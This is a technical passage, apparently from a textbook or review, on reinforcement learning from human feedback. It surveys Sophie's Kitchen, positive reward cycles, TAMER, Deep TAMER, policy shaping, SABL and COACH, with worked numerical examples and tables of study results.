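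The researchers expected feedback to tail off, as it had with Cobot, but it became more frequent. Participants gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, until many were giving about one reward for every action. Several said they gave more once they realised it was working. The two results are compatible because the participants in the kitchen were preparing the agent for a test that determined their pay, and they could stop when they thought it was ready. Cobot's users had no such test and encountered the agent day after day.

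The same people stopped attaching rewards to objects when they saw that doing so had no effect. They were adjusting their teaching to the learner, whereas the standard theory assumes a fixed reward function.

### Guidance and undo

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed three changes to the agent: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that showed what the agent was about to do, and a visible response to errors. In the redesigned game, the left mouse button still sent feedback, while the right button selected an object. If the teacher selected an object just before the agent acted, the agent tried to choose an action that involved it. A click on the bowl now affected the upcoming decision, as the teacher intended, instead of the previous action. The agent also looked back and forth between objects when it was undecided, so teachers could see when it needed help.

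Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) tested the guidance channel in another user study, reported in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, and found significant improvements on several measures. Suay (2016) quotes figures showing that, with guidance, expert teachers needed on average 30% fewer runs of the task and non-experts 49% fewer.

After negative feedback, the agent's next action was an "undo" that reversed the last one, if possible. A robot told "Bad" after stepping west from b2 would step back to b2. The teacher would see at once that the robot had received the feedback, and the robot could try something else from the same square. Some mistakes, such as a fall down the stairwell, can't be reversed. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, builds on the finding that people use praise and blame differently. According to MacQuarrie's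 (2012) summary of the later journal article on the game, the agent learned faster with the undo response.

Another way to handle suggestions about the future is to let people judge the agent's intended actions. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes an interface with two buttons for approving or disapproving of what the agent has done and two more for what it appears to be about to do.

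Suay and Chernova tested guidance on a real robot, a small humanoid called Nao. It had to photograph an object on a table, pick it up and drop it into the correct one of two cups. All its reward came from the teacher. By clicking on part of the table or one of the robot's shoulders, the teacher could reduce its eleven actions to between two and five. In the small version of the task the robot saw each object simply as plain or patterned, which gave 360 states. In the large version it had four rough measurements of each object, which gave 6,480. The results are averages of three trials:

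| Version | Guidance | Training time | Robot's actions | States visited | Guidance messages | Net reward given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | 18 min | 135 | 22 | 0 | −45 |
| Small | Yes | 14 min | 82 | 11 | 44 | +17 |
| Large | No | 55 min | 367 | 69 | 0 | −75 |
| Large | Yes | 31 min | 201 | 43 | 114 | +58 |

Guidance helped more in the large version, where the robot could enter more irrelevant states. It also turned the teacher's net reward from negative to positive, because the robot made fewer mistakes. But the teacher had to send more messages. With guidance, the robot needed 53 fewer actions in the small version and 166 fewer in the large one, while the teacher sent 44 and 114 more messages, respectively. Suay was the only teacher, had practised many times, and followed a fixed schedule for giving rewards and guidance, so the results describe a best case.

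### How praise for progress can trap a learner

Guidance removes some of the messages that do not belong in the reward. But a learner that maximises reward adds up the messages it receives, and this more basic problem remains even if every message is a sincere judgement of the last action.

Put the robot on a3, three steps west of the charger. The teacher gives +1 for each step east and 0 for each step back west, and this feedback is the only reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot can compare two plans:

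Go to the charger: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

Step east and back west for ever: 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Going back and forth is worth almost twice as much. Adding the charger's own reward of 1 to the teacher's praise raises the first plan's value to only 3.52. If the teacher gives −0.5 for each step back, going back and forth is still worth (1 − 0.45) / 0.19 = 2.89, which is more than 2.71. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle, meaning that the learner returns to where it started with a net gain. The bonus for stepping from b1 to b2 created the same problem. Potential-based shaping avoids it by making the rewards around any loop cancel, but a person who praises progress has no reason to make them cancel.

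The incentive to turn back is strongest on c3, because the next step east ends the episode and so ends the praise. Finishing from there is worth 1. If each step back is penalised by p, turning back and then going back and forth forever is worth (0.9 − p) / 0.19. The robot therefore finishes only if p is more than 0.71, so the teacher has to blame a step back nearly as strongly as they praise a step forward. People who tend to praise more than they blame are unlikely to do this. The teacher could instead give a much larger reward for the last step, but with no penalty for stepping back, that reward would have to be more than 4.74. Rewarding only the arrival would also work, but learning would again be slow, which is the problem praise was meant to solve.

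The bakers succeeded even though the agent in Sophie's Kitchen had a discount factor of 0.75, at which turning back on c3 would still be worth 1.71 if it carried no penalty. Baking probably offers fewer rewarding loops, since the agent cannot reverse many of the steps, such as mixing the batter, and earn praise for them again.

### Incentive or message

Teachers could still avoid these cycles if they thought of praise as an incentive and adjusted it when a learner exploited it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested whether teachers do this. They distinguished learners that maximise the sum of their rewards from learners that treat each reward as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wants.

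The second kind of learner uses Bayes' rule. Suppose exactly one of the robot's four moves from b2 is correct, the robot has no initial preference, and it expects to hear "Good" after 90% of correct moves and 10% of wrong ones. If it hears "Good" after going north, the probability that north is correct rises from 25% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 75%. A second "Good" for the same move raises it to 96%. More praise makes the robot more certain that north is correct, but gives it no reason to return to b2 to be praised again.

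The test used a virtual dog in a garden of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, keeping off the four tiles of flowerbed. If a teacher rewards every correct move and punishes every wrong one, the dog can walk up, up, right, down, down and left, back to its start, and collect four rewards and only two punishments on each loop.

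In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. They could respond with an electric shock, scolding, nothing, praise or a treat. Thirty-six people produced at least one positive cycle, a loop of moves that earned a net positive reward. A loop that included punishment counted only if the participant had also judged that a dog would prefer that mixture to nothing. With each move scored from −1 to 1, the six-step loop earned an average total of 1.20. Fifteen people gave feedback that closely followed whether each move was correct. Another 16 rewarded any move along the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn rewards by walking up and down it.

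The researchers repeated the test with 80 people, using one scale for treats and shocks and another for praise and scolding, because the first might seem like incentives and the second like messages. Nearly the same number of people produced cycles with each, 36 of 40 with physical rewards and punishments and 35 of 40 with verbal ones.

Teachers might also praise generously at first and withdraw the praise later. To test this, the researchers had people train a single dog whose apparent progress was scripted. When the dog walked the six-step loop after two days of perfect behaviour, 24 of 37 teachers gave it a net reward, a result first reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015). With seven perfect days, the average net reward for the loop fell to 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People still rewarded the intermediate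 steps, but less than before, so their feedback depended partly on what the dog could already do.

The hardest test for the incentive view came when people trained real learning algorithms. In three studies with 180 participants each, a person taught one of six learners for ten "days" of up to ten moves each. Four of the learners maximised reward and two treated it as evidence. People taught all six to stay on the path, but were much more successful at getting the two that treated reward as evidence into the house. The other four tended to stay outside and collect praise, yet their teachers did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps more than other teachers did. In the first study, people were less successful with the learners that maximised reward more effectively. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

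All six algorithms learned the task from a simulated teacher that punished backward steps and moves into the garden and gave a reward only for reaching the house, so the algorithms were not the problem. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly as messages. The experiments show what people do by default, on a map chosen because it has loops and with at most 100 moves to work out how the learner behaves. Someone who understood the problem might be able to avoid it. People also seem to expect others to use punishment as a message. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expected a harmless punishment that carried a message to work as well as a harmful one.

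When a learner has only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, both interpretations of praise lead to the same behaviour. Cobot was close to this case. For most users its learned preferences hardly depended on the state, and a roll call did not help it earn more praise later. Adding up praise and blame therefore did little harm, though it does harm when one action determines which praise the agent can earn next, as on the robot's floor.

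A designer can reduce the harm by lowering the discount factor, which makes the learner less far-sighted. If steps back carry no penalty, turning back on c3 is worthwhile only when the discount factor is above about 0.62. At a discount factor of 0 the cycles disappear, because the robot considers only the next verdict, which is close to how TAMER treats praise. But such a robot can no longer work backwards from the charger to the squares that lead there, so the teacher's feedback has to guide it along the whole route.

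## Praise and blame treated as a judgement of the last action

*TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement; Knox and Stone, 2008) removes the task's own reward and has the agent learn to predict the number its trainer would give for each action in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction. Because it considers only the next rating, it has no reason to go back and forth collecting praise.

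An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot consider only the immediate reward, because it often has to accept a poor reward now to get a better one later. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's feedback already takes long-term effects into account. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) illustrates this with checkers. The usual reward in checkers is 0 until the game ends, so the learner has to work out which moves decided the game. A human trainer can criticise a move as soon as the agent makes it, even if the agent has not lost any pieces yet, because the trainer knows the move will lead to trouble. If trainers do this reliably, they solve the credit assignment problem for the agent, which only has to learn from examples what the trainer approves of. Knox and colleagues presented this as a conjecture and had not tested it.

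### Learning to predict a verdict

If h is the trainer's number and Ĥ(s, a) is the agent's prediction of it, the simplest update after each verdict is

Ĥ(s, a) ← Ĥ(s, a) + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)]

This is the Q-learning rule with a discount factor of 0 and with h in place of the reward. Suppose all the predictions for b2 are 0, α is 0.5, and the trainer says "Bad" (−1) after a step west. The prediction for west falls to −0.5. The predictions for the other three moves are still 0, so the robot tries one of those moves next time. Knox and Stone found that their agents needed no random moves, because a trainer who keeps blaming what they dislike pushes the agent to try something else. But if the trainer says "Good" about the detour west, the prediction rises to 0.5 and the robot takes the detour every time until the trainer objects, which a trainer who does not know about the shorter route will never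 do.

In Tetris, pieces made of four blocks fall onto a board and full rows disappear. The board has 200 squares and more than 2²⁰⁰ possible states, far too many for a table of predictions. Knox and Stone described it with 22 features, including the height of each column and the number of holes (empty squares with a block somewhere above them). An action was the final position of a piece, which the agent represented by the resulting changes in the features. The prediction was a weighted sum of these changes. After each verdict, the agent adjusted each weight by α × error × change in the feature.

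Suppose all the weights are 0, α is 0.1, and the trainer gives −1 to a placement that makes one hole and raises the tallest column by two rows. If we consider only these two features, the weight for holes falls to −0.1 and the weight for the tallest column to −0.2. The agent now predicts −0.5 for a placement with the same effects on any board, so one judgement applies to a huge number of states. It also predicts −0.4 for a placement that raises the column by two rows without making a hole, which the trainer may not mind, so the agent needs later feedback to learn the difference between the two placements.

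When the trainer gives no feedback, a TAMER agent makes no update. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer may be distracted, or may have stopped because the agent already does what they want. The agent therefore keeps what it has learned when a satisfied trainer stops responding, whereas a Q-learner would unlearn it. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a learning method that gives more weight to recent feedback. However, this weighting can also make an agent unlearn good behaviour when the praise for it changes.

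### Feedback that arrives late

The Tetris agent placed less than one piece a second, so the trainer could judge each placement before the next. In faster tasks, the agent has already taken more actions by the time the feedback arrives. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) therefore spread the feedback over several recent steps. Each step's credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, given an assumed distribution of reaction times.

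Their example of a fast task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car acts about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that a signal comes between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds after its target and that all delays in this range are equally likely. If a signal arrives exactly at the end of a step, the credits are:

| Step | Time before the signal | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 s range | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
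| Latest | 0–0.15 s | 0 s | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

Each credit is the overlap divided by 0.4 seconds, the width of the range. The agent multiplies each step's features by that step's credit, adds the results, and compares its prediction for this mixture with the trainer's number. If the four steps share no features, all the weights start at 0 and α is 0.5, "Good" raises the predictions for the steps by 0, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

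The trainer probably meant only one of these steps. Crediting the others does little harm when neighbouring steps are similar, as they often are in a car that accelerates the same way for half a second. A slow trainer causes more trouble, because if they take 0.8 seconds to respond, the step they meant gets no credit and later steps get all of it. Knox and colleagues had suggested a smoother distribution, with a long tail for slow responses, based on a 1984 study of how quickly people search a display and press a button.

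Neither distribution gives credit to future steps, although most people in Sophie's Kitchen gave rewards for what they wanted the agent to do next. Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions. In the experiments, Knox and Stone told the trainers not to respond to an action before it happened, so the results come from people who were told to give the kind of feedback the algorithm needed.

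### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
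| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER produced a decent player far sooner than any of the other methods, but three of them eventually cleared between 48 and almost 9,000 times as many lines. Measuring training time in games also overstates TAMER's speed advantage, because games last longer as the agent improves. An agent that clears no lines fills the board after about 50 pieces, while clearing 66 lines takes at least 165 pieces, and the trainer can respond to every one. The trainers had practised beforehand, received tips on strategy and competed for a prize.

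Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further. Knox and Stone suspected technical reasons for the agent's low peak performance. The constant step size may have kept the weights from settling, and a linear model that can represent an excellent policy may not be able to represent a trainer's judgements. The trainers may also have reached the limit of what they knew about the task, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Knox and Stone hoped to raise the peak by fine-tuning the agent with the task's own reward.

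Nineteen people used TAMER to train Mountain Car agents. The car starts between two steep hills and has to go back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. Each person trained three agents for 20 episodes each, the first for practice. Knox and Stone compared the other agents with two versions of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. One version was tuned for the first 3 episodes and the other for the first 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and then performed about as well.

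Results varied widely around the averages. Agents from the five best trainers consistently outperformed both versions of Sarsa, while agents from the five worst did somewhat worse than the 20-episode version. Whether a human trainer was better than a well-tuned automatic learner therefore depended on the trainer. Knox and Stone used the same runs to select the best and worst trainers and to compare them, so luck probably exaggerates the gap. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, so technical training does not explain the gap.

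In Mountain Car, the right action is often to accelerate away from the goal. A trainer who praised only movement towards the goal could leave the car stuck on the slope, because a TAMER agent learns about the task only from the trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone's instructions for students of artificial intelligence guarded against this by having them drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest strategy. These trainers therefore knew the long-term effects of the actions before they gave any feedback.

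### Learning from the screen

A linear model needs a designer to choose good features. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The network's input was the two most recent screen images, a total of 51,200 numbers. The agent could move up, move down, bowl or do nothing, and it could spin the ball once after releasing it.

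Fifteen minutes of feedback would not be enough to train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues trained the image-processing part in advance. They had an agent play at random and trained a network to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct the images. They then left the first network unchanged, so the trainer's feedback only had to train a small network that turned the 100 numbers into a prediction for each action.

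The program also used each verdict many times. It stored every verdict with the steps it might refer to and trained on stored verdicts every ten steps, while a new one came only about every 25 steps. It assumed a delay of 0.2 to 4 seconds between an action and the verdict on it, so at 20 frames a second, one verdict applied to about 76 frames.

After 10 minutes of practice, nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes and gave about 1,000 signals. The agents' average score passed that of their trainers after 7 minutes and that of a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their own trainers. This is possible because a person can recognise a good throw without being able to make one reliably.

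Five other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Double DQN and A3C, two leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time, also failed when given 15 minutes, and had done poorly at this game even after 50 to 100 million steps. These comparisons leave out the experience that Deep TAMER used to learn to compress images. They also do not separate the improvement due to compression from the improvement due to reusing feedback. Bowling suits the method because a trainer can watch the ball roll and judge the throw within seconds.

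### Counting verdicts as evidence

A TAMER agent's prediction approaches 1 after a few verdicts of "Good", and further praise hardly changes it. The agent does not record how certain it should be. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues treated each verdict as uncertain evidence about which action is right. They assumed that a trainer's "right" or "wrong" is correct with probability C, which they called the trainer's consistency.

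Suppose an action has received r verdicts of "right" and w of "wrong". The probability of these verdicts is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ if the action is right and (1 − C)ʳCʷ if it is wrong. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

where Δ = r − w. For a trainer with C = 0.8, one "right" gives 0.80, and two give 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. Five verdicts of each kind leave the probability at 0.5, as if the trainer had said nothing. If C is 0.5, the verdicts are no better than coin tosses and the formula ignores them.

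If each state has exactly one right action, the agent can give each action a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ. Suppose the robot on b2 has heard "right" twice after going north and "wrong" once after going west. With C = 0.8, the weights are 16 for north, 0.25 for west, and 1 each for east and south. Dividing north's weight by the total gives it a probability of 0.88.

The agent also uses the task's reward to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. Griffith and colleagues multiplied these probabilities by those from the trainer's feedback. If the robot's own experience gives probabilities of 0.1 for north, 0.6 for west, 0.25 for south and 0.05 for east, the combined probability of north is 0.78, so the trainer's three verdicts outweigh the robot's mistaken preference for west. As the robot gains experience, its own probabilities move closer to 0 or 1 and can eventually outweigh a mistaken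 trainer's feedback.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that counting verdicts still converts them into values. That is true, but the agent still has no incentive to collect praise. Such an incentive caused problems in experiments where Griffith and colleagues added feedback to the reward instead. In the game Frogger, the agent could get into endless loops if a verdict was worth more than one point. In Pac-Man, it moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came close.

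These experiments used small boards and a simulated teacher, and measured reward over 300 episodes. With a teacher that always responded and was always right, policy shaping achieved 77% of the possible improvement over learning alone in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger, compared with 54% and 11% for feedback as reward. When the teacher responded half the time and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping did better in Frogger (22% against 5%) but slightly worse in Pac-Man (13% against 17%). With a teacher that was right only 55% of the time, policy shaping did about as well as learning alone, whereas feedback as reward made the Pac-Man agent do worse.

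The designer has to estimate C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted almost all the feedback. An estimate of 1 made learning faster in both games, but it is risky because a single wrong judgement rules out an action permanently unless a contradictory one follows. The simulated teacher also always judged the intended action, and Griffith and colleagues left delay for later work.

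Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the test with 26 people. They expected people to be worse teachers than a program that knew a winning strategy, but people were better:

| Source of verdicts | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People | 462 | 413 |

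The simulated teacher was based on only one way to win and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong, while people accepted several strategies. The people judged videos in which Pac-Man paused after every move, so they had time to think and the program could match each judgement to the right move. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later extended the method to deep reinforcement learning in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, again with simulated experiments.

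Recommending actions to an agent may help more than improving how it uses praise and blame. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a study in which Krening and Feigh compared criticism with action recommendations. Recommendations took less training time, produced better performance and gave users a better experience.

### What silence means

Cederborg and colleagues' participants gave no feedback about 30% of the time. TAMER and policy shaping both ignore silence, but it can be informative because some trainers respond only when the agent is right and others only when it is wrong. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), developed an algorithm that learns from silence too, called SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning).

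SABL describes a trainer with three probabilities. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, and stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action they consider right and μ⁻ after one they consider wrong. The overall probability of silence is therefore (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a right action and εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one.

Suppose the robot goes north from b2, hears nothing, and had previously considered all four moves equally likely to be the right one. With ε = 0.05, the same silence has very different meanings:

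| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence if north is right | Silence if north is wrong | Probability that north is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Praises and blames equally | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Mostly blames | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |

SABL must be told in advance which kind of trainer it has. A second version, I-SABL, infers this during training. Once explicit praise or blame has shown which actions are right in some situations, the program can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after right actions or wrong ones. It then uses that pattern to interpret silence in other situations, which may change its estimate of the right actions. It repeats these two steps until the estimate stops changing.

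Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms online. Users trained a cartoon dog to chase rats by running in one of four directions. The rats appeared at twelve points around the screen. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions. A learner similar to TAMER did so in 17%, and one that counted silence as a reward of 0, as Cobot did, in 19%. SABL's lead must have come from how it used explicit verdicts, because the researchers had set μ⁺ and μ⁻ to the same value, which makes silence uninformative. For example, SABL counted only the last verdict on each action, so a trainer could correct a mistake.

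The second study tested whether interpreting silence helped. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Many of the users had experience training dogs, and the researchers thought such users were more likely to reward good behaviour and ignore the rest.

Trainers' use of praise and blame varies with the setting. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions from these two studies. Trainers mostly praised in 125 sessions, used praise and blame about equally in 93, and mostly blamed in only 6. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used the two about equally in 446 of 519 sessions. A fixed assumption about what silence means could therefore suit one group and fail with another.

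A wrong assumption about what a trainer's silence means can be worse than no assumption. Loftin and colleagues tested SABL with simulated trainers on a grid with 192 possible tasks. With a trainer that mostly praised, SABL needed 65 steps on average to identify the task if it assumed the correct habit and 153 if it ignored silence. If it assumed that the trainer mostly blamed, it failed in most runs, because it treated every silence after a mistake as approval. I-SABL started with no information about the trainer's habit and needed 69 steps.

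In Cederborg and colleagues' study, treating silence as approval improved the results, even when the researchers had told teachers that Pac-Man would treat it as disapproval. This does not prove that people mean approval when they say nothing, because the moves in the videos were better than random ones, and labelling all of them "good" also worked better than labelling all of them "bad".

### When the trainer cannot see what follows

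All these methods rely on the trainer to rate the best action highest, but trainers may not do so even when they can see the whole task. In the garden experiment by Ho and colleagues, for example, many people rewarded moves away from the house as well as moves towards it. A TAMER agent would then predict the same praise for both moves and would not favour the one towards the house.

The problem is worse when the trainer does not know what an action will lead to. Suppose a hidden switch on a2 turns off the charger. The robot goes north twice and then east three times, and the trainer praises each of the first four steps. During the last step the trainer notices that the charger's light is off, and says "Bad" as the step ends. If each step takes a second, the delay range from Mountain Car assigns all the blame to the last step, which was good.

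Deep TAMER's wider range does not help. It gives the last step a credit of 0.21 and the three before it 0.26 each, but the step onto a2 gets 0 because it began more than 4 seconds ago. A range long enough to include that step would spread the blame over all five. The robot could then identify the harmful step only by comparing many runs, some that cross a2 and some that do not, which is the slow process the trainer was supposed to replace. A trainer who knows about the switch can say "Bad" as soon as the robot reaches a2. TAMER relies on the trainer to assign credit, so it works only if the trainer can do so correctly.

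Knox and Stone listed tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results among those that might require changes to TAMER, and the experiments with people mostly avoided such tasks. A hole in Tetris is visible as soon as the piece lands, and the dog's choice of direction did not affect where the next rat appeared. The closest case is the second Pac-Man board in Cederborg and colleagues' study, where learners sometimes ate the centre pellet before the other one. This earned points immediately but could leave Pac-Man with no escape from the ghost. It happened even with people's verdicts, and some learners took around 750 games to settle on a good strategy. The people had judged recorded games beforehand, so they could not object when a learner picked up the habit. The learners recovered because they also received the game's reward, which a TAMER agent would not have had.

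## Praise and blame relative to what the learner already does

TAMER and policy shaping treat praise or blame as information about the action itself. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued that human feedback is policy-dependent, meaning that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. A trainer would then praise a mediocre action by a poor learner but criticize the same action by a good one.

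Some earlier findings suggested that feedback depends on what the learner already does. Cobot's users gave less feedback once it had adapted to them, and the teachers in the garden experiment by Ho and colleagues gave smaller rewards to a dog that had already behaved perfectly for a week. But trainers may also give less feedback because they are tired. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted a case where feedback on the same step would change from positive to negative, a change that tiredness would not explain.

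### One step, three histories

They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest safe route. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50, where zero meant "do nothing" and the labels included an electric shock, scolding, praise and treats.

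Each dog made three trips, and the program fixed its behaviour in advance. On the third trip every dog took the alright route, so all the participants judged the same first step. Only the first two trips differed:

| First two trips | Change on the third trip | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Improving | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
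| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Feedback for the improving dog differed significantly from feedback for each of the other two, which is strong evidence that feedback does not depend only on the action and the state. But not everyone judged the step by improvement. At least half the people with an improving dog gave about 24 or more, so others must have punished the step to bring the mean down to 9.8.

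The advantage fits the results less well. If a dog takes its usual step, the advantage of that step is 0, and if it does worse than usual, the advantage is negative. The degrading dog should therefore have received the harshest feedback. Instead the steady dog did, though the difference between these two groups was not significant. People with a steady dog had already watched it take the same detour twice, and may have been annoyed that their feedback had no effect. Participants knew the dog's label before they saw the dog move, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the label from the effect of the behaviour. The comparison also covers only one step on one small map.

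### How a mediocre action changes sign

Suppose a learner has three actions in some state, worth 0, 5 and 10, and already behaves well everywhere else. MacGlashan and colleagues use a case like this to show how the advantage of the middle action changes. The state value rises as the learner comes to choose better actions:

| Learner's current behaviour | State value | Advantage of the 0 action | Advantage of the 5 action | Advantage of the 10 action |
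|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes each action a third of the time | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action's advantage falls from +5 to −5 although its consequences stay the same. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage will first praise this action as a step in the right direction and later blame it as a step back. The trainer will also praise the best action less and less as it becomes a habit, and will respond most strongly to the largest improvements. Behaviour analysts, who study how reward and punishment change behaviour, recommend all three practices to trainers.

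### A person in place of the critic

Some reinforcement learners, called actor-critic algorithms, already calculate an estimate of the advantage. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates state values and, after each move, compares what happened with what it expected:

r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If the critic's values are correct, this error equals the advantage on average. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if a trainer's feedback also resembles the advantage, the trainer can replace the critic. They called the resulting algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). An unrelated algorithm that learns from corrections, COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans, has the same acronym.

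Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, and f for the trainer's feedback. The update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in this direction and blame moves it the opposite way. If the trainer says nothing, f is 0 and the policy stays the same. A policy gets more feedback on the actions it takes often, and dividing by π(s, a) compensates for this.

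Suppose the robot stores one number for each of its four moves from b2 and makes the probability of each move proportional to e raised to that number. All four numbers start at 0, so each move has a probability of 25%. The robot goes west and the trainer says "Bad" (−1). With α = 0.5, the number for west falls by 0.375 and each of the others rises by 0.125. The probability of going west drops to 17%, and the other three rise to 28% each. The feedback has changed the robot's behaviour directly, whereas a robot using TAMER would have learned to predict what the trainer will say.

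In fast tasks, COACH has to allow for the trainer's reaction time. The version for such tasks, Real-time COACH, applies feedback to the state and action from d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions. At each step it updates the trace and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

where s and a come from d steps ago. The decay rate λ determines how far back a verdict reaches. At 0, it affects a single action. On a robot that acted every 33 milliseconds, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. They used one trace with a λ of 0.95, in which an action keeps about 21% of its credit after a second, and another with a λ of 0.9999, in which it keeps about 83% after a minute. The trainer selected a trace by choosing which reward to give.

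### What the convergence result requires

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the trainer's feedback is on average

f = Q(s, a) − v(s)

The quantity v(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in the state. The advantage is the special case where v(s) is the state value. Other choices also work because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so adding the same bonus to the feedback for every action does not change the average update.

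This makes COACH more tolerant of trainers' mistakes than its link with the advantage suggests. For example, the robot that goes north from b2 half the time falls down the stairs the other half. A trainer who has seen only falls may think it always goes east, and so compare each action with a state value of 0 instead of 0.405. That trainer would rate north at +0.81, west at +0.656 and east at 0. The true advantages are +0.405, +0.251 and −0.405, so every rating is 0.405 too high and the average update does not change. Likewise, the harsh feedback for the steady dog would do no harm if people would have been equally harsh about every other step from that square. MacGlashan and colleagues report the feedback on only one step, so we cannot tell from their results whether people would have been.

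Estimating Q(s, a) correctly is harder because it depends on what the learner will do after the action. MacGlashan and colleagues write that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know this exactly. In practice, the trainer has to infer the policy by watching. The trainer also has to know what each action leads to, so COACH doesn't protect against consequences the trainer doesn't know about, such as a hidden switch on a2 that turns off the charger.

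*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes another limitation. COACH has no discount factor, so it can choose the wrong action if the trainer gives plain rewards instead of advantages. In the paper's example, going right earns 10, and going left earns 4 and then 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH values left at 14. The paper proposes a variant, E-COACH, that discounts later updates, and proves that it converges with three kinds of feedback: the task's own rewards, advantages, and scores of 1 for a correct action and 0 for any other.

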